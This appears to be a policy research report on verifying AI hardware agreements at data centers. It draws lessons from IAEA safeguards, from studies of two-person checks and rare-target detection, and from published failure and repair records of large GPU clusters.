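Routine work can accidentally block a surveillance camera's view. At one facility, someone brought a large toolbox into an area where the IAEA was filming nuclear material. The box hid part of the area and was big enough to hold the items stored there, so the facility's inventory had to be established again. The operator changed its procedures to use smaller toolboxes and worked with the IAEA to move the cameras so that forklifts would not block them. Plastic sheeting around construction work, lead blankets and overhead cranes can also block the view. In a server hall, the most likely obstacle is the lift that holds a GPU shuttle during a repair, because it has to stand directly in front of the open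 machine.

Power failures are another cause, so some operators label IAEA plugs and circuit breakers in English and the local language to keep people from unplugging a camera by mistake. The instruments also need maintenance, typically new backup batteries every two or three years. A verifier's own equipment would therefore require more visits to an AI data center.

A blocked camera or broken seal does not show that anyone has taken anything, so the IAEA verifies the material itself. Inspectors check the items' locations and identities, weigh them, and measure the radiation they emit. If that is not enough, they ask the operator to take samples for laboratory analysis. For large stocks, they measure a random selection. Sometimes re-verification is impossible. If an operator moves spent fuel into dry storage while an IAEA instrument is not working, the agency may have an anomaly that it can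 never resolve. An AI verifier could avoid the equivalent problem with a rule that nobody opens a monitored server while its camera is not working, except in an emergency.

Measuring again works for a plutonium store because the main question is whether the plutonium is still there. If it weighs the same and emits the same radiation after a week without cameras, the gap has probably done little harm, unless the operator has borrowed material from another site to hide a shortfall. After a similar week in a data center, all the accelerators could still be in place but have been used for an undeclared training run. Re-verification could show which chips are in the hall and perhaps what firmware they carry, but not what they computed in the meantime. Gaps in coverage are therefore more serious for AI than for stored nuclear material, and a verifier would have more reason to pay for duplicate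 cameras and seals.

### Special reports

According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), INFCIRC/153 is the basis for the safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 68 of INFCIRC/153, a state must send the IAEA a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident leads it to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more than an agreed amount of nuclear material, or if containment changes unexpectedly in a way that makes unauthorized removal of material possible.

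Under the second provision, a state would have to report a collapsed wall in a plutonium store even if nothing was missing. The test depends on opportunity, as does the US Air Force's definition of a two-person violation. After a special report, the IAEA may carry out a special inspection to check the state's information.

For an AI data center, the equivalent might be a fire crew breaking into a sealed hall, or a flood that forces the operator to move racks. The threshold for a special report would be harder to define than at a nuclear facility. A nuclear state can say whether a hole in the wall is large enough to take a fuel assembly through. But changing a server's firmware may take only a few minutes' access, so a strict rule would require a report for nearly every unplanned opening.

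### Escorts for the inspectors

INFCIRC/153 also gives the state the right to have its representatives accompany inspectors, provided that they do not delay or impede the inspection. The operator may add its own escort, such as a security or radiation protection officer. Facilities often limit how many visitors one escort may take. The IAEA suggests naming alternates in case the chosen escort cannot be reached, and choosing an escort of the same gender as the inspector because the visit may involve changing rooms.

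Some escorts protect secrets. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's access to information and places, a state may ask for managed access, which restricts where inspectors go or what they see while still letting them do their job. The permitted reasons are to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The state should tell the IAEA beforehand when it expects to use managed access. An operator might, for example, route inspectors away from proprietary equipment.

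The Chemical Weapons Convention allows similar measures in its challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

Photographs are a common point of dispute. One nuclear site handled this by having security staff accompany the inspectors, help them take pictures that left out sensitive objects, and then review the pictures with them. The state and the operator may keep copies, while the IAEA either takes the originals to Vienna or leaves them at the site under its own seal. Leaving them on site would be useful for AI servers, because the verifier needs a reference picture of each server's interior to compare with later, and the operator may not want pictures of its hardware to leave the building.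 Inspectors could consult the pictures in the hall if they were kept there in a sealed cabinet.

Inspectors also leave most of the handling to the operator's staff. When the IAEA needs a sample of nuclear material, an employee takes it while the inspector watches. Some operators may not allow inspectors to do work with a risk of electrocution, whatever their training. The same arrangement would suit server repairs, since an operator would not want a foreign inspector working inside a running machine, and the inspector would not want to be blamed if it later failed.

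One repair may therefore need a technician, the verifier's observer and the operator's escort, plus a second technician if moving a GPU board takes two. The technician can't easily serve as the escort, because someone bent over an open chassis will not notice where the observer is looking. The operator could save labour by covering the neighbouring racks and by scheduling several repairs in the same aisle, so that one observer and one escort can attend each in turn. If the operator sent an observer home whenever no escort was available, it would be using its secrets to avoid inspection, which the INFCIRC/153 proviso about delaying inspectors is meant to prevent.

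### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the clearest recent case of lost continuity of knowledge. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). On 12 June, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons (IAEA, 2025).

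Some inspections resumed that autumn. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for all of Iran's declared facilities and material. In November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its Board of Governors that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the next day, according to a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear facilities were attacked.

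In that latest report, dated 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's declared highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was. Its last estimate, for 13 June 2025, included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities. The whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are also unknown. As a result, the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material.

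Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this failure of verification does not prove diversion by Iran. However, the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that satellites have recorded vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stores its 60% uranium. The pictures cannot show whether the vehicles carried any of it, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the new enrichment plant is.

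In principle, inspectors could find and measure the uranium again. In January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it first needed a report on the damaged facilities and the material in them, and then access to check that report. By mid-2026 the agency was calling verification "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice", as quoted in Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium*. The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. That month inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

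A state that had signed an AI agreement could shut inspectors out of its data centers in the same way. The verifier's passive seals might stay intact throughout, but no inspector could read them. Electronic seals that report remotely would keep reporting only until someone cut the power or the network connection.

Suspicion of spying has made the inspectors' return harder to negotiate. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran suggested that the money might tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering". Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. He has proposed that Iran restore access gradually and says the agency could resume work at short notice.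 Iran has ruled out a return to regular monitoring "under the present circumstances".

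## Whether a second person notices: incident reports and controlled studies

Two-person control, escorts and on-site inspectors help only if somebody notices another person doing the wrong thing. Official reviews of one well-known failure describe how several groups in a row missed the same mistake. Hospital researchers and psychologists have measured how often people catch mistakes.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

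On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crews believed the missiles were unarmed. A Pentagon task force led by Larry Welch, a retired general, investigated the causes and published its findings in the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

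Minot was sending old missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. Crews mounted the missiles six to a pylon and hung one pylon under each wing. Before this flight, maintenance staff swapped one of the planned pylons for another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They recorded the change in the movement plan but not in the internal work documents crews used daily. Those documents still listed the original pylon, which nobody had prepared. Its missiles still had their warheads but looked the same from outside as unarmed ones.

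Four groups should have caught the mistake. The crew that opened the storage facility was supposed to first establish which payload each missile carried, which should take about 45 minutes, but it did not do this properly and missed the warheads. The towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew each had to check again, and none of them followed the procedure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the flight crew inspected only one of the two pylons, the one with the unarmed missiles. After landing, the weapons sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew came to unload them. A convoy crew there followed its procedure and found the warheads.

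Suppose each of four groups misses a wrong payload one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all four would miss it one time in 10,000. At Minot the failures were related, because the groups shared a belief about what the pylon held and each could assume that an earlier group had checked it.

The procedures had also weakened over the years without adequate review above wing level. To save time, towing crews had begun hooking up trailers while the first check was still under way. Staff had once marked unarmed pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 they used one sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had dropped a form on which each group signed for the serial numbers of the bomber weapons it received, though it kept the practice for land-based missile warheads. Some crews did not take "verify" on their checklists to mean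 a physical check. Inspectors had not detected the changes, and a readiness inspection sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) judged nuclear surety "sound, but needs strengthening" and called for standardised inspections. Three and a half years after the incident, the Defense Science Board recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*.

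In an AI data center, the repair ticket would have the same role as the work documents at Minot. If the technician, the escort and the verifier's observer all rely on it, one wrong entry can mislead all of them. An observer who copies the serial numbers directly from the parts before seeing the ticket would not be misled by that entry.

The Minot error was discovered only because a fifth group did its job. Published incidents can't show what share of mistakes a second person catches, because a wrong pylon spotted at the first check leads to no flight and no public inquiry, and mistakes that nobody finds are never recorded. Nobody at Minot was trying to hide the warheads, so the case is weak evidence of how the same crews would have done against a colleague who was.

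### Nurses who check each other's work

Hospitals have the closest thing to a two-person rule whose effect has been measured. Many require a second nurse to check a dose before the patient receives it, especially for dangerous drugs, and researchers can count the errors that the second nurse misses.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how each check took place. A reviewer who did not know the type of check then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

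The study distinguished two kinds of check. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing it from the first. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses performed an independent check on 36 of them, or 1%, and a primed check on 92.5%. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Double-checking did not change the odds of an error by a statistically significant amount. The odds ratio was 0.89 (below 1 means fewer errors), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. Checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

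The interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because few doses went without a full check and the comparison group was small. The 36 independent checks are also too few to show whether independence helps. But the result still counts against any procedure that relies on counting signatures, since a hospital auditor would have seen more than 90% compliance.

For another 1,577 doses the check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. The checked doses had fewer errors, with an odds ratio of 0.71. Nurses may check more carefully when they think a dose needs it, or they may differ in other ways when they ask for help. The study could not separate these explanations.

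The wider literature is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three associated double-checking with fewer errors, one found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. Across the studies, nurses carried out required checks for between 52% and 97% of doses. A 1992 trial covering 129,234 doses on geriatric wards recorded 2.12 errors per thousand doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, but it relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors.

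In one of the good studies, a randomised trial with a simulated patient, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Among nurses working under an independent double-check rule, 33% caught the wrong dose and all caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of nurses working alone. The trial had only 43 pairs of nurses, so its estimates are very imprecise, and the two groups handled different drugs. Still, it is one of the few studies to compare single and double checks.

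Double-checking appears to work less well in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had been made before the nurses' double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses discussed the wrong step aloud without recognising the error.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, responded to the review by Koyama and colleagues by defending independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The data are compatible with this position, because the evidence against double-checking mostly concerns primed checks, and researchers have seen too few independent ones to settle whether they work much better.

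In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken double-checks and how hospitals have tried to stop this. The causes include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Nurses also deliberately skip checks when the risk seems low or when they trust their own and each other's accuracy. An observer who has watched the same technician do a hundred repairs without a problem would have similar reasons to relax. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record each check improved compliance in some studies, but Zhao and colleagues describe the evaluations as limited and inconsistent.

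### Searching for something that is almost never there

Nurses encounter errors fairly often, but an escort in a server hall might never see sabotage. People are worse at finding a target when few of the cases they check contain it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an early experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe a similar rise across many tasks, from about 10% to 30–40%. When targets are rare, people can usually still tell them from harmless items, but they demand more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms.

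Training does not remove the effect. In several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues cite, radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. Miss rates at work can be higher still. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although real jobs involve difficulties besides rarity, such as poor images and time pressure.

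Part of the explanation may be inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of cases. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

Many obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several:

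- Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect.
- Showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough.
- Filming them improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare.

Some studies found that a second searcher reduced the effect, but Wolfe and colleagues found no benefit when two people searched together. This resembles the hospital evidence, since people searching together can influence each other much as nurses do in a primed check.

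Feedback can also make observers less likely to report a problem. Caruso and colleagues review recent experiments with road hazards and blood-cell images in which the rarity of targets made people more reluctant to report one only if they were told after each case whether they had been right. Repeatedly hearing that they were right to report nothing apparently teaches people to expect nothing. If the same is true in a server hall, a verifier should not tell its observers after every uneventful repair that all was well.

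### Whether more people make a site safer

A verifier might add a second observer to catch what the first one misses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear sites for much the same reason. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards may produce less security.

Sagan gave three reasons. First, backups can fail together from a common cause, and each new guard might be working with the attackers. Second, people do less when they expect colleagues to cover for them, which he calls social shirking. Third, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which he calls overcompensation. Minot fits the first two reasons fairly well, because the groups shared an assumption and several skipped a check that another group was also supposed to make.

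Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends on how strong these effects are, which nobody had measured publicly. He compared Sagan's example, in which one guard working alone is 75% effective, with alternatives, two of which keep that starting point. If each of *n* guards has effectiveness *e* and they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. Sagan's example takes 15 percentage points off everybody's *e* for each guard added. Bunn instead multiplied everybody's *e* by 0.85 for each added guard, and then by 0.95. Worked out for up to six guards, the three versions give the following effectiveness for the whole group:

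| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points per added guard | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the multiplying version more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think that guards become useless at six. He also drew a curve in which a lone guard is only 10% effective and each added guard makes the others more effective until the force reaches ten. On that curve, a group of nine is almost 100% effective. A later computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, so it doesn't settle the size of the effects either.

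In all three versions in the table, the second person helps. The versions differ on the effect of adding a third or later person, and a server repair may already involve a technician, the verifier's observer and the operator's escort. These people have different jobs, so they have less opportunity to shirk than guards on the same patrol. The risk of shirking would grow if the verifier sent two observers to watch the same technician. The verifier would do better to give each observer a separate task, such as having one record the serial numbers while the other follows the parts.

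Bunn also worried that sites that expand their guard forces quickly may overwork existing guards, rush background checks and hold down pay. Interviews suggested that all three had happened at some US nuclear power plants after 2001. But a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks, and a small one may not. One traitor also matters less among 20 guards than among five.

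As a remedy, Bunn proposed testing how a guard force's size affects its performance, using the mock attacks that US nuclear sites stage with harmless weapons. He wanted people independent of the guards to design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. However, guards know when a mock attack is happening, so the exercises hide the inattention that Sagan worried about.

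There is less evidence for rotating which observer accompanies which technician. Rotation should weaken personal trust and make collusion harder to arrange. Koyama and colleagues note that a checker's confidence depends partly on whose work they are checking and that junior nurses may not correct senior ones. Both are reasons to expect rotation to help, but their review includes no trial of it, and a new observer would know less about the equipment.

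### Planting tests

Airports can test screeners without announcing each test. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately identifies it as a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

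Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve the search itself. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among 11 shapes like the letter L. Real targets appeared in 10% of 250 trials. The researchers added 50 trials in one of two ways. They either scattered them through the session, all with a target, or grouped them halfway through, with a target half the time. Students learned the right answer after each added trial. Both versions raised detection of the real targets without producing more false alarms.

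In the second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often they planted each letter. Detection improved most for the letter planted most often. When the researchers planted only one letter, students got no better at finding the other. The researchers then tracked the eyes of 32 students, who found 75.6% of real targets with planted tests and 68.0% without. With planted tests, the students looked earlier at shapes resembling the target they had met most often, but they did not inspect more items before giving up.

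A fourth experiment suggested that planted tests work because people come to expect the target more often, so the number of tests may matter more than the feedback.

Staging the same test repeatedly in a server hall would mostly train observers to find that one kind of tampering. If the verifier always plants an extra network card, its observers may get better at spotting network cards and no better at spotting a blocked sensor. The verifier would have to plant many kinds of tampering and keep changing them, and its observers would still get no better at spotting methods it had not thought of. In some settings, having two people check may be a cheaper alternative. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its subtitle that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

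Planted tests would still be useful for measuring lapses that signed forms would not reveal, even if the tests did not make anyone better at noticing errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital exercise with deliberate mistakes, only 55% of participants identified the wrong drug and 60% noticed that the patient's wristband did not match the record. The median participant completed one of the seven items in the double-check.

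Each observer would see few tests. If the verifier stages a test in one repair out of 50, an observer sees 20 tests in 1,000 repairs. An observer who catches 16 of them scores 80%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 56% and 94%. Pooling all observers' scores would give a usable figure for the procedure, but would be little help in deciding whom to retrain.

If the operator's technician carries out the fake tampering, the operator learns when the tests happen and what the observers look for. The verifier could avoid this by altering some of the photographs its staff compare after a repair, as airports do with X-ray images. For tests of live observation, it could use its own technicians and spare servers at a training site, though these tests would be somewhat less realistic.

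### The thousandth identical repair

Unlike participants in most of the laboratory work, an escort watching a live repair gets only one look at a component going into place. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and baggage screeners examine images that stay in front of them until they decide to move on. The escort's task is closer to those in older vigilance research, which used brief signals and also indicated that people find rare ones less often. A recording would allow a second look. Comparing the finished interior with a reference photograph would turn most of the job into searching a still image, for which the laboratory results are a better guide.

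The laboratory figures probably overstate how well an escort would do. In the experiments, targets appear in at least 1% of trials, sessions last a few hundred trials, and participants know the target in advance. A technician's thousandth repair might be the first with anything wrong, and the escort might not know what to look for. It would be reasonable to assume that observers miss at least 30% of visible tampering until tests with planted tampering show that they do better.

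A miss rate of that size reduces the benefit of sending technicians in pairs. If one technician in a thousand is dishonest, a random pair will almost never consist of two dishonest people, but it is about twice as likely as a single technician to include one. If either person could tamper with the server and an honest partner misses tampering 30% of the time, about 6 repairs in 10,000 would be open to unnoticed tampering, compared with 10 in 10,000 for a technician working alone. At a 50% miss rate, the pair would be no better than one person. If the second person only watches and never touches the server, the risk at a 30% miss rate falls to about 3 in 10,000, which is a good reason to keep the verifier's observer away from the tools.

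These calculations count only a watchful partner's ability to detect tampering. The benefit of a pair could be larger, because a technician who thinks there is a 70% chance of being caught may not try to tamper at all. None of the hospital or laboratory studies measured deterrence, because the errors in them were either accidents or planted by the researchers.

This evidence also leaves out opponents who adapt. Unlike a nurse who makes a mistake, a saboteur can wait until the observer is looking away, create a distraction, and pick a method that has already worked. An operator bent on cheating can rehearse on its own servers and watch the verifier's observers for months to learn which repairs bore them.

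How much that matters depends on how many times the operator has to succeed. An operator who diverts accelerators through false repairs must succeed many times. If observers miss each attempt 30% of the time, and the misses are independent, all of ten attempts would go unnoticed about six times in a million. An operator trying to fill a hidden site with the 1,250 or so boards estimated earlier would almost certainly be caught. But if the operator has found a substitution that none of the observers can recognise, the misses are no longer independent, and later attempts are no riskier than the first. Someone who only needs to disable one sensor or load one altered piece of firmware has to succeed once, and may leave nothing visible for an observer to notice.

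## How often AI servers are opened for repair: failure records

The number of repairs a verifier's observers would have to watch depends on how often AI servers break in ways that need a technician at the machine. Several companies and the University of Illinois have published failure records for AI clusters, but most of these records don't count repairs.

If a GPU stops responding during a training run spread over a thousand servers, the whole run halts because the servers exchange results at every step. This is called a job interruption. Software then resets the GPU or reboots the server, which often fixes the fault without anyone entering the hall. If it doesn't, a technician has to go to the machine, perhaps only to pull the part out and push it back in, which is called reseating. The technician fits a new part only if reseating fails.

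One site could truthfully report four very different numbers for the same month. The verifier needs the number of service events, including those where a part is only reseated, because the enclosure is opened either way. Interruption records omit some of these events, because a server with several power supplies keeps running when one fails.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of second-hand hardware, gives the clearest split between resets and replacements. It covers 128 V100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA model, over one year. Of 58 incidents, 50 typically needed only a restart or reboot. The other eight needed five new processors, two network cards and one GPU. Counting all 58 incidents as replacements would overstate the number by a factor of about seven. The cluster is too small to give a reliable GPU failure rate, since one failure among 128 GPUs in a year is compatible with a true rate anywhere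 from almost zero to about 4%.

Some records give a failure rate without stating whether it is a percentage of servers or of GPUs. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, a daily rate of 0.1% would mean 12 or 13 failures a day if it is a percentage of servers, or 100 if it is a percentage of GPUs.

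*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of servers crashed per month on average over two years, and 5% in the worst case. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as 2–5% of nodes (servers) having hardware failures each month, but IBM counted crashes, and the range runs from an average to a worst case. IBM's figure also leaves out faults that slow a server without crashing it. In one such case, a faulty power card made a single server run at about a third of its normal speed, which slowed a job on 768 GPUs.

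### What stops a training run

The best-known failure record, published in 2024, is from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on H100 GPUs, which are no longer NVIDIA's newest. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, as cited in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs in its paper.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months and 4 million jobs on two other Meta clusters, one with about 16,000 A100 GPUs and the other with about 8,000. For jobs on more than 128 GPUs, it counts a failure when the scheduler recorded a dead server as the cause, or when a serious health check failed around the time the job did. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34. Many of these failures came from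 network links and lost connections to file storage, which may not require opening a server.

The rates also varied widely over time. On the larger cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A handful of servers with bad network links caused one spike. In other months the count rose because engineers had added a health check that revealed faults that had probably been there before. Kokolis and colleagues give no absolute rate for GPU replacements, but they report that technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster and suggest that its workloads put more stress on the hardware. A verifier therefore couldn't safely apply one site's repair rate to another, even with the same owner and the same type of server.

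Lablup, a South Korean software company, analysed a newer cluster of 504 B200 GPUs in 63 servers. It recorded 17 failure events in 55 days, ten of them with an NVIDIA fault code. Going by the recommended response to each code, six needed a GPU reset, two a server reboot and two only a restart of the job. The two reboot cases had a code that means a GPU has dropped off the server's internal connection. Lablup is inconsistent about this code, which it lists elsewhere as a reason to stop retrying and contact support.

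Lablup describes only one GPU replacement in detail, and it had no fault code. The GPU had been replacing worn memory rows with spares, slowly at first and then quickly, until it had used 254 spares. Technicians replaced the GPU after the server stopped recognising it. A verifier who expected a logged fault code before every replacement would have treated this legitimate repair as suspicious.

The gap between errors and repairs is even wider on the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) counted 63,253 errors on 848 A40 and A100 GPUs over 855 days. About 61% were memory errors of a single type, and one GPU produced 99% of those. Failed servers were back in service after 0.3 hours on average, which suggests that a reboot was usually enough. If a reboot fails, the server stays out of service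 until someone replaces the GPU, but Cui and colleagues don't say how often that happened. They think staff probably replaced the few GPUs with the most serious memory faults.

The table scales all the records to 100,000 accelerators to make them comparable. The scaling is crude for the smallest clusters, since it multiplies the 128-GPU record by almost 800.

| Record | Unit counted | Equivalent per day at 100,000 accelerators |
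|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | Job failures | 81 |
| Lablup | Failure events | 61 |
| Llama 3 | Unexpected interruptions | 47 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | Job failures | 29 |
| *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* | Server crashes | 8 (21 in the worst month) |
| *DumpsterCluster* | Parts replaced | 17 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | GPUs replaced | 2 |

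The first four rows agree fairly well, considering that they cover three generations of GPU. A site of this size should expect a few dozen interruptions a day. Replacements are much rarer, but there is much less evidence about them.

### Spare capacity

Operators keep spare servers so that a training run can resume while they deal with a broken one. Cui and colleagues used Delta's records to simulate how much spare capacity a large job would need. They assumed a month-long job on 800 GPUs, with a 1% chance of a GPU failure in any hour. The job needed 20% more GPUs, or 160 spares, if recovery took 40 minutes, but only 5% more if it took five minutes.

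The 5–20% range is an estimate of the spares needed, not of how many machines are awaiting repair. Even if the 1% hourly failure rate applied to each GPU separately, 800 GPUs would have eight failures an hour, and about five would be recovering at any moment. The failure rate also comes from the error counts, and a few defective GPUs account for most of those errors. Cui and colleagues estimate that removing the worst GPUs and fixing three common kinds of hardware error would raise each server's availability from 99.5% to 99.9% and cut the spares needed from 20% to 5%.

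IBM keeps about 10% of its servers as a buffer. Lablup's cluster had three spares for a job that needed 60 servers, and operators often filled the spare places with servers they distrusted. After one hardware replacement, the GPU software licences had not been renewed for the new hardware, so the server couldn't rejoin the pool and the job failed to restart for hours. The operators solved this with licences that could move between machines. A verifier's register of approved serial numbers could cause the same delay, but the verifier couldn't make approvals transferable, because the register exists to tie approval to particular hardware.

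A larger pool of spares would make it cheaper to leave broken servers sealed until an observer is free.

### What technicians do to the machine

Most of the records give little detail about the repairs. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's process more fully because it presents software built to tell the company's technicians which part to repair. Monitoring software takes a suspect server out of service and tests it for many hours. If the server fails the tests, the diagnostic software identifies the likely faulty part from more than 100 that technicians can replace on site, then prescribes the next action for that type of part. A technician first reseats a suspect processor, replaces it if that doesn't work, and replaces the motherboard as a last resort. The server is retested after each action, and an expert takes over after too many failed attempts.

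A single fault can therefore lead to several openings on different days. Wen and colleagues don't publish the average number of attempts, but they report that the new software cut average time out of service by 18.3% for servers with H100 GPUs and 16.1% for servers with Google's own accelerators, compared with the hand-written rules it replaced. Those rules could also cause unnecessary swaps. When a server had both memory errors and a slow internal connection, the rules called for repairs to both, although the faulty memory was causing the slow connection.

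The label on a fault can mislead in the same way. When several GPUs in a server went missing at once, the software recommended repairing the PCIe connections, which link the components inside the server, in 76.3% of cases, and the GPUs themselves in 8.5%. When only one GPU is missing, that GPU is usually faulty.

Google's technicians sometimes record the wrong action, which Wen and colleagues mention as a source of noise in their training data. Repair tickets written in good faith will therefore contain some errors, and a verifier comparing them with a seal log would need a way to resolve mismatches without treating each one as evidence of cheating.

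Who does the repair depends on the part. At IBM, the operations team replaces failed memory modules itself, and those servers return relatively quickly. The manufacturer usually has to fix or replace a failed GPU board or NVLink system (the connection between GPUs inside a server). IBM names GPU boards as a primary cause of crashes. *SIGMA* (2025), which covers a cluster of about 1,700 to 2,100 newly introduced accelerators, reports that repair time was limited mainly by the accelerator supplier's servicing schedule. So repairs that change accelerators, which matter most to a verifier, would often involve an outside engineer.

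Even an inspection longer than NVIDIA's 20-minute stress test would add little to a server's downtime if other operators test for as long as Google does and technicians are as slow to arrive as Wen and colleagues say.

Whether neighbouring machines keep running during a repair depends on the rack's design. Meta's research clusters had two separate servers in each rack, so a technician could remove one and leave the other working. In NVIDIA's GB200, a whole rack of accelerators works as one system. A technician can replace a failed power supply without stopping the rack, but Kokolis and colleagues expect the unit of repair to grow from a server to a rack. Operators would then have a reason to work around small faults and leave the rack closed, which would make service events fewer but more urgent. The records above include no repair rate for GB200 racks.

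### Service events per day at a site with 100,000 accelerators

The Llama 3 run gives a high estimate for accelerators. If each of the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs had led to a repair, the yearly rate would be 148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54, or about 6.1%, which is about 17 repairs a day for 100,000 accelerators. The true number of swaps was probably lower, because some GPUs would have recovered after a reset, and one bad GPU could interrupt the run more than once. But the run used "up to" 16,384 GPUs, and a smaller average would raise the rate.

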